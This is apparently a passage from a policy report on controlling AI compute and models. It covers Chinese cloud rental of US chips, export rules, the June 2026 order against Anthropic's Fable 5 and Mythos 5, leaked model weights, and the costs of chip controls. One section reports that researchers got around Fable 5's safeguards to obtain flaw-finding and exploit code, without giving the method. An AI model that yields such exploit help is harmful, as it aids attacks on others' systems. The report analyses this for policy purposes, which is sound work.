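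Nobody knows how much US compute Chinese companies rent through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, started with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted chips that their owners do not rent out, chips sold to China and chips that the leading American developers use. That left about 9 million, which is an upper limit because it assumes that Chinese customers rented every available chip. Press reports of actual deals gave a lower figure of 670,000. King thinks the truth is probably near the lower figure, which would still raise China's compute by more than 60%.

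Cloud providers could narrow this range from their own records, but King knows of none that has given the figure to the public or the US government. Before the rules changed in November, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a forecast that China's remote access would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

### The November 2026 rule

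The new American restrictions apply to chips in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The data centre's owner needs a licence if it takes on such customers later. Suppliers and data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

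"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. INF Tech's rental was about seven times that size and Tencent's about 45 times. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as a unified whole. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future chips. That threat is serious for a growing provider but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs.

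The rule immediately affected Chinese companies' plans. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Alibaba warned that it could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. Both companies were talking to investors, whom they had little reason to alarm. Lau also expected Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run, as critics of the controls had predicted.

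Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that strict enforcement would double America's lead over China in available compute in 2027, from 6 to 12 times. That scenario also includes a crackdown on smuggling and an end to H200 sales, so the cloud rule alone would have a smaller effect.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The rule controls the movement of chips. A sale to a data centre in the United States is not an export, so BIS has little power over who rents the chips there. Tan warned that restricting rentals only at foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America instead. They may hesitate, because American intelligence agencies can see more of what they do there.

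The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by treating remote access to a controlled chip as an export. BIS could then require licences for cloud services at home and abroad and punish providers that broke the rules, though the Act itself would not ban anything. A version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a new one in 2025, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported in mid-November that it too had passed the House. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January.

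A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would allow but not require providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Two members of the House introduced it in June 2026, and one sponsor said it would give companies the "legal clarity" to report. The bill could help providers that want to cooperate, but it would have no effect on those that prefer not to look for misuse.

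### Where the checks fail

A provider's records describe the customer who signed the contract. If that customer is a reseller, the provider may never learn who uses the chips, as with Shenzhen University. A foreign subsidiary or a shell company can also hide a user. American guidance from June 2026 addressed subsidiaries that buy chips, and Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that lawyers saw it as a clarification rather than a new restriction. The November rule tries to prevent such concealment by looking to the ultimate parent company, but the provider still has to find out who the parent is, and Tan points out that anonymous companies can conceal this.

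Some providers may not want to find out. Megaspeed, for example, was a cloud provider with Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its export blacklist, until 23 November 2026, at least 22 months after the investigation began.

Providers outside American jurisdiction are a smaller problem for now, because the rule applies to American chips in any country. A data centre that used only Chinese chips would not be covered, but Tan says Chinese suppliers have very few to export.

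Companies that own their chips have no outside provider to check on them. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to these companies, so that a developer cannot avoid the rules by calling its work internal. But Google or Meta would then be keeping records on itself. Developers that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have outside providers that could check their figures, though some of those providers are also their investors or competitors.

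### When a job fits a small provider

A customer can also divide work among several providers, so that each sees only a small order. Efficiency gains make this easier. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s today, which few providers can supply. The table shows how many unconnected data centres would have to share the run for each to stay under the November rule's limit. The figures ignore the compute lost by splitting the run.

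| | If the requirement falls 3× a year | If it falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 43 | 43 |
| In one year | 15 | 5 |
| In two years | 5 | 1 |
| In three years | 2 | 1 |

Coordinating 43 data centres would be very hard, and somebody would probably notice, but coordinating five would be much easier. At the faster rate, within two years a single data centre could host the whole run without a licence. A customer willing to train for a year instead of 90 days would need fewer data centres, because 760 H100s can perform almost 10^25 FLOP in a year.

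The rule's definition of linked data centres might cover some of these arrangements, but it describes sites that share work as a unified whole. No single provider would know that its customer was combining its chips with another provider's. Adding up the total would require a central register of large rentals covering all providers, which none of these American rules would create.

Tan suggests limiting the strictest checks to blacklisted companies and their affiliates, auditing customers who pass a compute threshold, and reviewing only clusters large enough to train leading models. This would keep the work manageable for BIS, which already struggles to enforce its hardware rules, according to government auditors. The approach suits a policy of slowing China's most advanced developers, but not a policy of keeping a particular ability from smaller developers.

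### Privacy, surveillance and market power

Cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect the privacy of work that may include medical records or trade secrets. Heim and colleagues reply that a provider can estimate how much compute a customer uses, and for what kind of work, mostly from data it already holds and without opening any files. This answers the privacy concern well for large training runs, but less well when a regulator wants to know what a model can do, because finding out would require the access that customers fear.

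Even basic records can be sensitive. A competitor or government that sees a sudden order for thousands of chips can infer that the customer is about to train a new model. American law already allows intelligence agencies to collect information from cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Tan presents this as a possible reason to let Chinese companies keep renting, since the United States can learn about their progress. Foreign governments and companies could reasonably avoid American providers because of it. Limits on what providers keep and who may ask for it would help, but foreign customers would still have to trust American courts to enforce them.

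The checks could also strengthen the largest cloud companies. A compliance team that costs $1 million a year would use 0.1% of revenue at a provider with $1 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $10 million. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because their proposal covers only providers with large AI clusters and customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more. Their argument holds only while the threshold stays high. If regulators lower it to keep covering models with a particular ability as training gets cheaper, the rules will also apply to the small providers that the proposal was meant to spare.

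Some policies would favour large cloud companies on purpose. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, the Trump administration lets Chinese companies rent American chips but steers them to the largest American cloud companies. The government would have fewer providers to supervise, and America's lead over China in compute would shrink from sevenfold in 2027 to between threefold and fivefold by 2030. Under strict enforcement, the lead in 2030 would be between fivefold and seventeenfold, depending mainly on how many chips China can make.

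### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have applied know-your-customer rules for decades, with discouraging results. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze well under 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. Ronald Pol, a money-laundering researcher, calculated in 2020 that compliance costs were more than a hundred times the sums that governments recovered from criminals. Bank records also help investigators solve other crimes, and the checks may deter some people, but the rules clearly do not stop most money laundering.

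Cloud providers have an easier task than banks when checking their largest customers. Banks must check enormous numbers of customers, most of whom bring in little revenue. A cloud customer that rents 760 H100s all year at $3 per chip-hour pays about $20 million, so the provider can afford to visit its offices and find out who owns it. A customer that needs 32 H100s for 90 days pays about $70,000 a month and looks like many university groups and start-ups. Checking customers of that size would be much more like the checks banks do, in both cost and results.

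Banks' customers also split transactions to avoid attention. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking up a payment to stay below that amount is itself a crime. A similar law for compute would let prosecutors charge a customer who deliberately divided a training run, if someone could link the separate parts.

The $10,000 limit has not changed since the 1970s. Inflation has lowered its real value, so it catches more transactions every year. A fixed compute threshold, by contrast, catches less as AI becomes more efficient.

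## The record of control over models: leaks, hosting sites and access orders

The developer of a closed model can control its use more closely than a cloud provider can, but control over an open-weight model largely ends once people download it. Governments, developers and hosting sites have tried to restrict both kinds of model. In June 2026, the US government took a leading closed model offline worldwide with a single letter.

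### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations, for defending computer systems. Within three days, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to point out several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

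A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept their access. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the order, points out that people sign up with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. An American could also pass the model's answers to someone abroad. Better identity checks would have let most American users keep their access, but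 people could still have got around the ban.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but twelve days into the ban the government had still not publicly explained its concerns, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

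Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, when he let a list of American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised to find and deal with security risks, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but rejects harmless programming requests more often.

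### A new reading of export law

BIS can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by sending it a private "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

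Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, says nobody had previously used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

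The order's treatment of remote use was also new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Lutnick assumed in his letter that BIS already had power over remote access. The pending Remote Access Security Act would give it that power.

Rozenshtein compares the order with narrower controls that the government could have chosen:

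| What the control covers | Whom it affects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with the weights | Ordinary users never receive the weights, and the company may need those employees to fix the problem |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for help with a controlled product, such as hacking software | It depends on how well the company's filters work |
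| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Remote use may not count as an export |

The government might argue that letting people use a model gives away its technology, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government's legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

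No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June after some of its developers, Canadians working from Canada, lost access to the model they relied on. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's legal powers, but it dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government could therefore send a similar letter to another company, which would have no ruling to rely on.

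### Speed and collateral damage

Both models were offline by midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived. The same department took at least 22 months to blacklist the cloud company Megaspeed. Anthropic could comply so quickly because the models ran only on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled.

The order was fast but imprecise. Lutnick's legal grounds concerned foreign military intelligence, but his letter covered all foreigners, and in complying Anthropic cut off Americans as well. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The first American organisations waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back, and the public waited 19 days for Fable 5. Companies that had built the models into their products also had to find every internal tool that might automatically send requests to the models.

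Some of the people affected were working on security. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter against the restrictions.

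Relations between American developers and foreign testers may have suffered for longer. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, although American bodies had tested it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the June order played a part.

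The government has also restricted models without issuing an order. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. No existing customers lost access, since OpenAI had not yet released the models. Such requests depend on the company's willingness to comply, and an executive order of 2 June had made even pre-release testing voluntary. The requests also come with no published standard by which outsiders can judge the government's choices.

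A closed model is not perfectly secure either. In April 2026, a few members of a private chat group reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used previously leaked information to guess where the model was located. But they had no copy of the model, so Anthropic could still lock them out.

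### Weights that got out

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. A week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public. The link led to a torrent, which lets people who have downloaded a file pass pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

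The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Someone with a 100-megabit-per-second connection can download them in about three hours. The copy works as well as the original without a password, updates or further contact with Meta, and Meta has no list of who has copies. If 10,000 people had copies and investigators deleted 99% of them, 100 people could still share the model again.

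On 20 March, Meta asked GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove the llama-dl repository on copyright grounds. According to Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), GitHub applied the request to all 403 repositories in the network because Meta said most of the copies also infringed its rights. Eleven days later, a formal objection, *DMCA Counter Notification via Email* (2023), argued that nobody could hold copyright in LLaMA, partly because Meta had trained it on publicly available data. Meta also sent a request to Hugging Face, where osanseviero, in *Legal issue(s)*, invited Meta and the page's owner to discuss it publicly.

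Copyright was a poor tool for removing models even where sites cooperated. Only the owner can invoke it, so a government could not use it to remove a dangerous model that the developer had chosen to publish. Meta also took more than two weeks to send GitHub the notice, and by then the torrent had spread the files widely.

Deleting a model within hours of its release can also be too late. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it the same day because they had forgotten a required test for offensive output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face. The release was the developer's own mistake, not a theft, and the developer could not undo it.

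Governments have done little to control weights directly. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the control did not apply to open-weight models because nobody can contain them after publication. Governments could use such a rule to punish a company for sending its weights abroad, and it could give developers a reason to guard them better, but it offers no way to recover leaked weights.

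### What hosting sites have removed

The best evidence on removal comes from image models that people use to make sexual or other fake pictures of real people without their consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a University of Oxford study, examined the public descriptions of thousands of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. It found almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict identifiable people. Of these, 96% targeted women, and many were openly meant for making intimate images. The variants had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each on average, although one person may account for many downloads.

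Most of these variants were small additions to a published model such as Stable Diffusion. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set to use alongside them. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports that this can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, such as an RTX 3090.

The variants already broke the sites' rules, but payment companies had more influence. In May 2025, Civitai lost its card processor, so users could no longer buy the site's currency for generating images or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai banned all models of real people that month, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. Many users moved to a competitor,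 Tensor.Art, which announced its own restrictions in July under similar pressure.

A payment company can act without a court order and can threaten a site's whole income. This gives it a lot of power over commercial sites but none over people who share files for free. It also chooses its own targets, and the public has little say.

Users had saved copies of many of the banned models. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face through an archive site that linked to each one's new location. Hugging Face removed some tools for making fake sexual images after press investigations in 2025, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that it later still hosted many others. In July 2026, the investigative group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on the site, and seven produced fake nudes without the group trying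 to get around safeguards (OECD, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes*, 2026).

The law partly explains this. Sharing such images is illegal in the United States and Britain, but neither had an explicit ban in force on distributing the tools, though Britain had passed one. Hosts therefore rely mostly on their own policies, which they apply unevenly. Hugging Face once removed several models that imitated China's president, Xi Jinping, singing, but kept similar ones of President Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

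### What removal achieves when copies remain

Removing a model from a popular site makes it harder to find, and some people will give up. Someone who knows the model's name and is willing to search will probably still get it. The investigations of Civitai and Hugging Face counted files rather than users, so they cannot show how many people gave up.

The value of removing a model depends on how the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose removal stops nine in ten would-be users. If the model makes fake sexual images, each user tends to harm different victims, so removal might prevent most of the damage and would be well worth doing. But if the model could help someone design a pathogen, the one remaining user might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and is probably more determined and skilled than the nine who gave up.

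Efficiency gains also make removal less effective. Few sites will host a terabyte-sized model for free, but people can share one compressed to fit on a gaming graphics card through almost any file-sharing service. Cheaper training also makes deleted models easier to replace. When a new variant takes only 15 minutes and 20 pictures to make, deleting the old one barely delays anyone who knows how to make another.

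### Filtering before release and limits on use

Some developers try to make a model less dangerous before they publish it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement between the two versions.

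Even after filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Mythos 5 in hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anyone could download the Kimi model less than five months after the US government barred all foreigners from Mythos 5. An access order can delay the spread of an ability, but this one could hardly have done so for more than five months. Filtering might work better for knowledge that a model cannot easily work out for itself, but hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Someone with suitable training material could also restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model.

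A government can instead restrict who uses a published model. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) says the report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models as an alternative.

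Federal contractors would have good reason to obey, because they could lose their contracts. Checking compliance would be harder, since a contractor may not know which model runs inside a product it has bought. The recommendation also addresses a different danger from the one behind the June order. It could make the government and its suppliers less dependent on Chinese technology, but it would not deter criminals without federal contracts from downloading the same models.

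### The dispute over open release

Those who favour publishing weights can point to Legion, whose Canadian developers lost their tools overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. If they had been running an open-weight model on their own computers, no letter to the model's developer could have stopped them. The R Street Institute expects the order to encourage other countries to build their own models or look for other suppliers, and Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer Chinese open-weight models. Companies also choose these models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly instead of relying on what a developer chooses to reveal.

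After the LLaMA leak, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to every malicious person who looked for it. This is a good argument against restrictions that a developer cannot enforce, but it is much weaker when the model stays on guarded servers.

The main argument against releasing open-weight models is that nobody can reverse the release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that nobody fully knew what such models could do, and argued that each new one in wide circulation raised the chance of someone discovering a dangerous ability. Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains commercially if others accept this view, but developers do have more control over closed models after release. Anthropic repaired the weakness that Amazon had reported in Fable 5 for all users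 in under three weeks. Microsoft could not withdraw WizardLM 2 a few hours after releasing it, and a developer that finds a flaw in an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope people switch.

Publishing a model's weights is therefore easiest to defend when its abilities are already widely available, because secrecy would then protect almost nobody. The case for waiting is strongest for the first models with a new and dangerous ability. If only one developer waits, however, the delay lasts only until a competitor publishes a similar model, which recent evidence suggests takes months. A longer delay would require the leading developers in both the United States and China to withhold their weights.

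## Estimates of what hardware controls cost

Even when everyone obeys controls on AI chips, chipmakers lose customers, other buyers may face delays, and the target country can retaliate or build up its own chip industry. Economists have measured American exporters' losses fairly well, but they know much less about the other effects.

### Losses to shareholders

The best-known estimate is that export blacklisting cost American suppliers about $130 billion in market value. It comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York of American companies that had a Chinese customer blacklisted by BIS. In the 20 days after the announcement, the suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% below the level estimated from their normal movement with the market. The average loss was $857 million across 156 suppliers.

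That figure is investors' guess at all the future profits the suppliers would lose, so it is not a yearly cost. It also covers few of the AI chip controls, because the blacklistings date from 2010 to 2022 and applied mostly to Chinese companies in telecommunications, transport and electronics.

The suppliers also lost business with Chinese customers that were not blacklisted. They ended 50 to 75% more of these relationships and formed 60 to 68% fewer new ones, perhaps because they feared that these customers would resell to a blacklisted company. Over the next three years, they did not make up for this with new customers in the United States or allied countries. In a later study, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that American mutual funds with more money in the affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns, so ordinary savers bear some of the loss.

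### Losses to the economy

A shareholder's loss is not always a loss to the country, since another American company may win the business. Effects on production and jobs are a better guide to the national loss. Crosignani and colleagues found that the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, compared with similar companies that also exported to China. Their investment did not fall significantly. The study did not track the workers who lost their jobs, and the national loss is smaller if most of them soon found new jobs.

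*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. It also studied companies affected by the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia. These companies went on to export less of their other products and less to other countries, apparently because losing one market had weakened them. Their average payroll also fell.

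The largest estimates come from a scenario that has not happened. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from a think tank that wants as few chip controls as possible, calculates what American companies would lose if they could sell no chips of any kind to China. China bought $151.3 billion worth of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7% of them:

lost sales = $151.3 billion × 0.507 = $76.7 billion

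lost research = $76.7 billion × 0.177 = $13.6 billion

The 0.177 is the share of revenue that the industry spends on research and development. ITIF also estimates that the industry would support 80,000 fewer jobs. In its mildest scenario, a 10% loss of Chinese sales, the industry would lose $7.7 billion in revenue and about 8,000 jobs. All these estimates assume that research spending and employment fall in proportion to sales.

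That assumption fits the chip controls poorly so far. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, compared research spending at 30 leading chip companies in the two years before and after the October 2022 controls. Spending rose by 68% at companies that the controls affected and by 27% at the others. The AI boom probably explains the difference, because the affected companies were the ones selling to AI data centres. The comparison therefore cannot rule out harm from the controls, but any harm was too small to stop research spending from growing quickly.

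Controls could in theory make the United States richer. Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024), in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, modelled the effects of the United States damaging China's chip industry. In the model, partial damage lowered American real income, while comprehensive damage raised it by moving production elsewhere and improving the prices at which the United States trades. Actual controls are closer to the partial case, since China still makes and imports many chips.

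### What Nvidia's accounts show

Nvidia's results show the cost of a sudden rule change. When the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia had a stock of chips it had designed for China and more on order. Game Industry Library (2025) reports that Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, about 10% of that quarter's revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 60.8% that quarter and 75% a year later. Nvidia also expected to lose $8 billion in sales the following quarter, according to a news report quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which is more than the loss for a full year in ITIF's mildest scenario.

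The charge and the lost sales affect the economy differently. Unsold H20s waste the work and materials that went into them. But if Nvidia can sell everything TSMC makes for it, a chip that cannot go to China goes to another buyer, and the economy loses little. Recent results fit this explanation. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, and licensed sales to China made up only 2% of it. The controls may still have cost Nvidia money, since it might have grown even faster with free access to China.

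Some of the cost to Nvidia and its customers is income for the US government. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that H200s passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The tariff on the full $2.4 billion of licensed sales that quarter would come to $600 million. The United States gained to the extent that Chinese customers paid the tariff through higher prices.

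Sales records by country can be a misleading measure of lost sales. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia's sales to customers with billing addresses in China fell from $3.7 billion to $2.8 billion in a year, while sales billed to Singapore rose 80% to $10.1 billion. Nvidia said that products billed to Singapore almost always went elsewhere, and that 99% of the revenue from controlled data-centre chips billed there came from customers based in the United States.

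### Buyers who were not the target

Most studies cover exporters, so there is little evidence on how much the controls cost universities, start-ups and gamers. Some of these buyers outside China may even benefit, because chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China add to the supply elsewhere.

Product specifications give some idea of how much performance gamers in China lose to export controls. The RTX 5090 exceeds the export limit of 4,800 in total processing performance, so Nvidia designed a version for China, the RTX 5090 D. Its advertised AI speed is 2,375 trillion operations a second, 29% less than the standard card's 3,352 trillion. Games rely mainly on other parts of the card, so gamers lose little, though a laboratory that bought it for AI research would lose more.

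The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited every country in its middle tier to the same number of chips, about 50,000 H100s over three years. Switzerland could have bought one chip for every 180 people, but India only one for every 28,000. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer would not have counted towards the limit, so most universities and start-ups would have been spared. The cost would have fallen mainly on companies that wanted to build large data centres, but nobody could measure that cost because the rule never took effect.

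Countries may still pay for protection against such rules. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the US government kept its legal powers when it withdrew the Diffusion Rule, and that it used its export powers again in June 2026 to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. Buyers that cannot count on American supply have a reason to pay for spare capacity or a second supplier. The European Union plans to spend €30 billion on large computing centres, though *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as mostly unfunded. Europe has other reasons to want these centres, so only part of that sum could count as a cost of American controls. The centres may also run on American chips, which would leave Europe dependent on American supply.

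### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang has long argued that the controls help Nvidia's Chinese competitors by giving them a market without Nvidia. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) makes the same case about Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but there is good evidence that controls can stimulate research in the target country.

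The most careful study, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drawn up a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18. The study compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. After the rule, the first group raised its research spending by 49.1% and its patent applications by 41.3% relative to the second. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications in those technologies.

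The same companies' imports of the restricted products from all countries fell by 55.4%, so the controls did deny them goods that they had not fully replaced from other foreign suppliers. Patents also measure effort better than success, because a company can patent many improvements and still be unable to make an advanced chip without ASML's machines.

China has bought much more of the chipmaking equipment it can still get. *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission study (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), uses monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024 to compare products under American controls with other products. American chip exports to China fell by 21%, but other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year. Equipment exports from the European Union rose by 139% and those from Japan by 65%. American allies profited from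 the controls while helping China to make its own chips. Some of these purchases were probably stockpiling ahead of tighter rules, and China had planned to expand its chip industry before the controls began.

Foreign Policy In Focus cites a May 2026 CSIS assessment that China responded to every tightening of the controls with more state investment. It also reports that China met 13.6% of its demand for chipmaking equipment domestically in 2024, against a target of about 50% for 2025.

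Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending the controls, which gave him a reason to choose a low figure. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. A 910C has about 80% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so 600,000 would equal about 480,000 H100s. The H200s held up in Hong Kong in November 2026 had more total computing power than those 600,000 chips would have.

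Beijing itself was keeping those chips out. AsiaOne reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Beijing is now willing to protect its chipmakers, which weakens the argument that lifting American controls would win back the Chinese market. Huang's supporters can reply that Beijing became willing only after years of American restrictions. That reply has some force, because China imported H20s on a large scale before April 2025.

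Both readings can be right, because the controls leave China with less computing power now but give it a stronger reason to build a competing industry later. If Low and colleagues are right that advanced Chinese lithography is about a decade away, a government worried about the next few years may accept that tradeoff. The controls are less effective at keeping China from reaching any fixed level of AI ability. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 40,000 910Cs if they ran as efficiently as H100s, and even Kessler's figure would be enough chips for five such runs at once.

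The controls may also have made it harder for the United States to learn about China's supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to a public ranking of supercomputers, after earlier announcements had often led to American sanctions. It suggests that chip controls gave owners another reason for secrecy, especially if they used smuggled chips. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would require the State Department to publish an assessment of the controls' effects on China and on American companies, according to Congress.wiki (2026).

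### Retaliation

China can retaliate by refusing to buy or sell. In 2023 it banned products of the American memory-chip maker Micron from critical infrastructure, and ITIF reports that Micron intends to stop supplying server chips to China.

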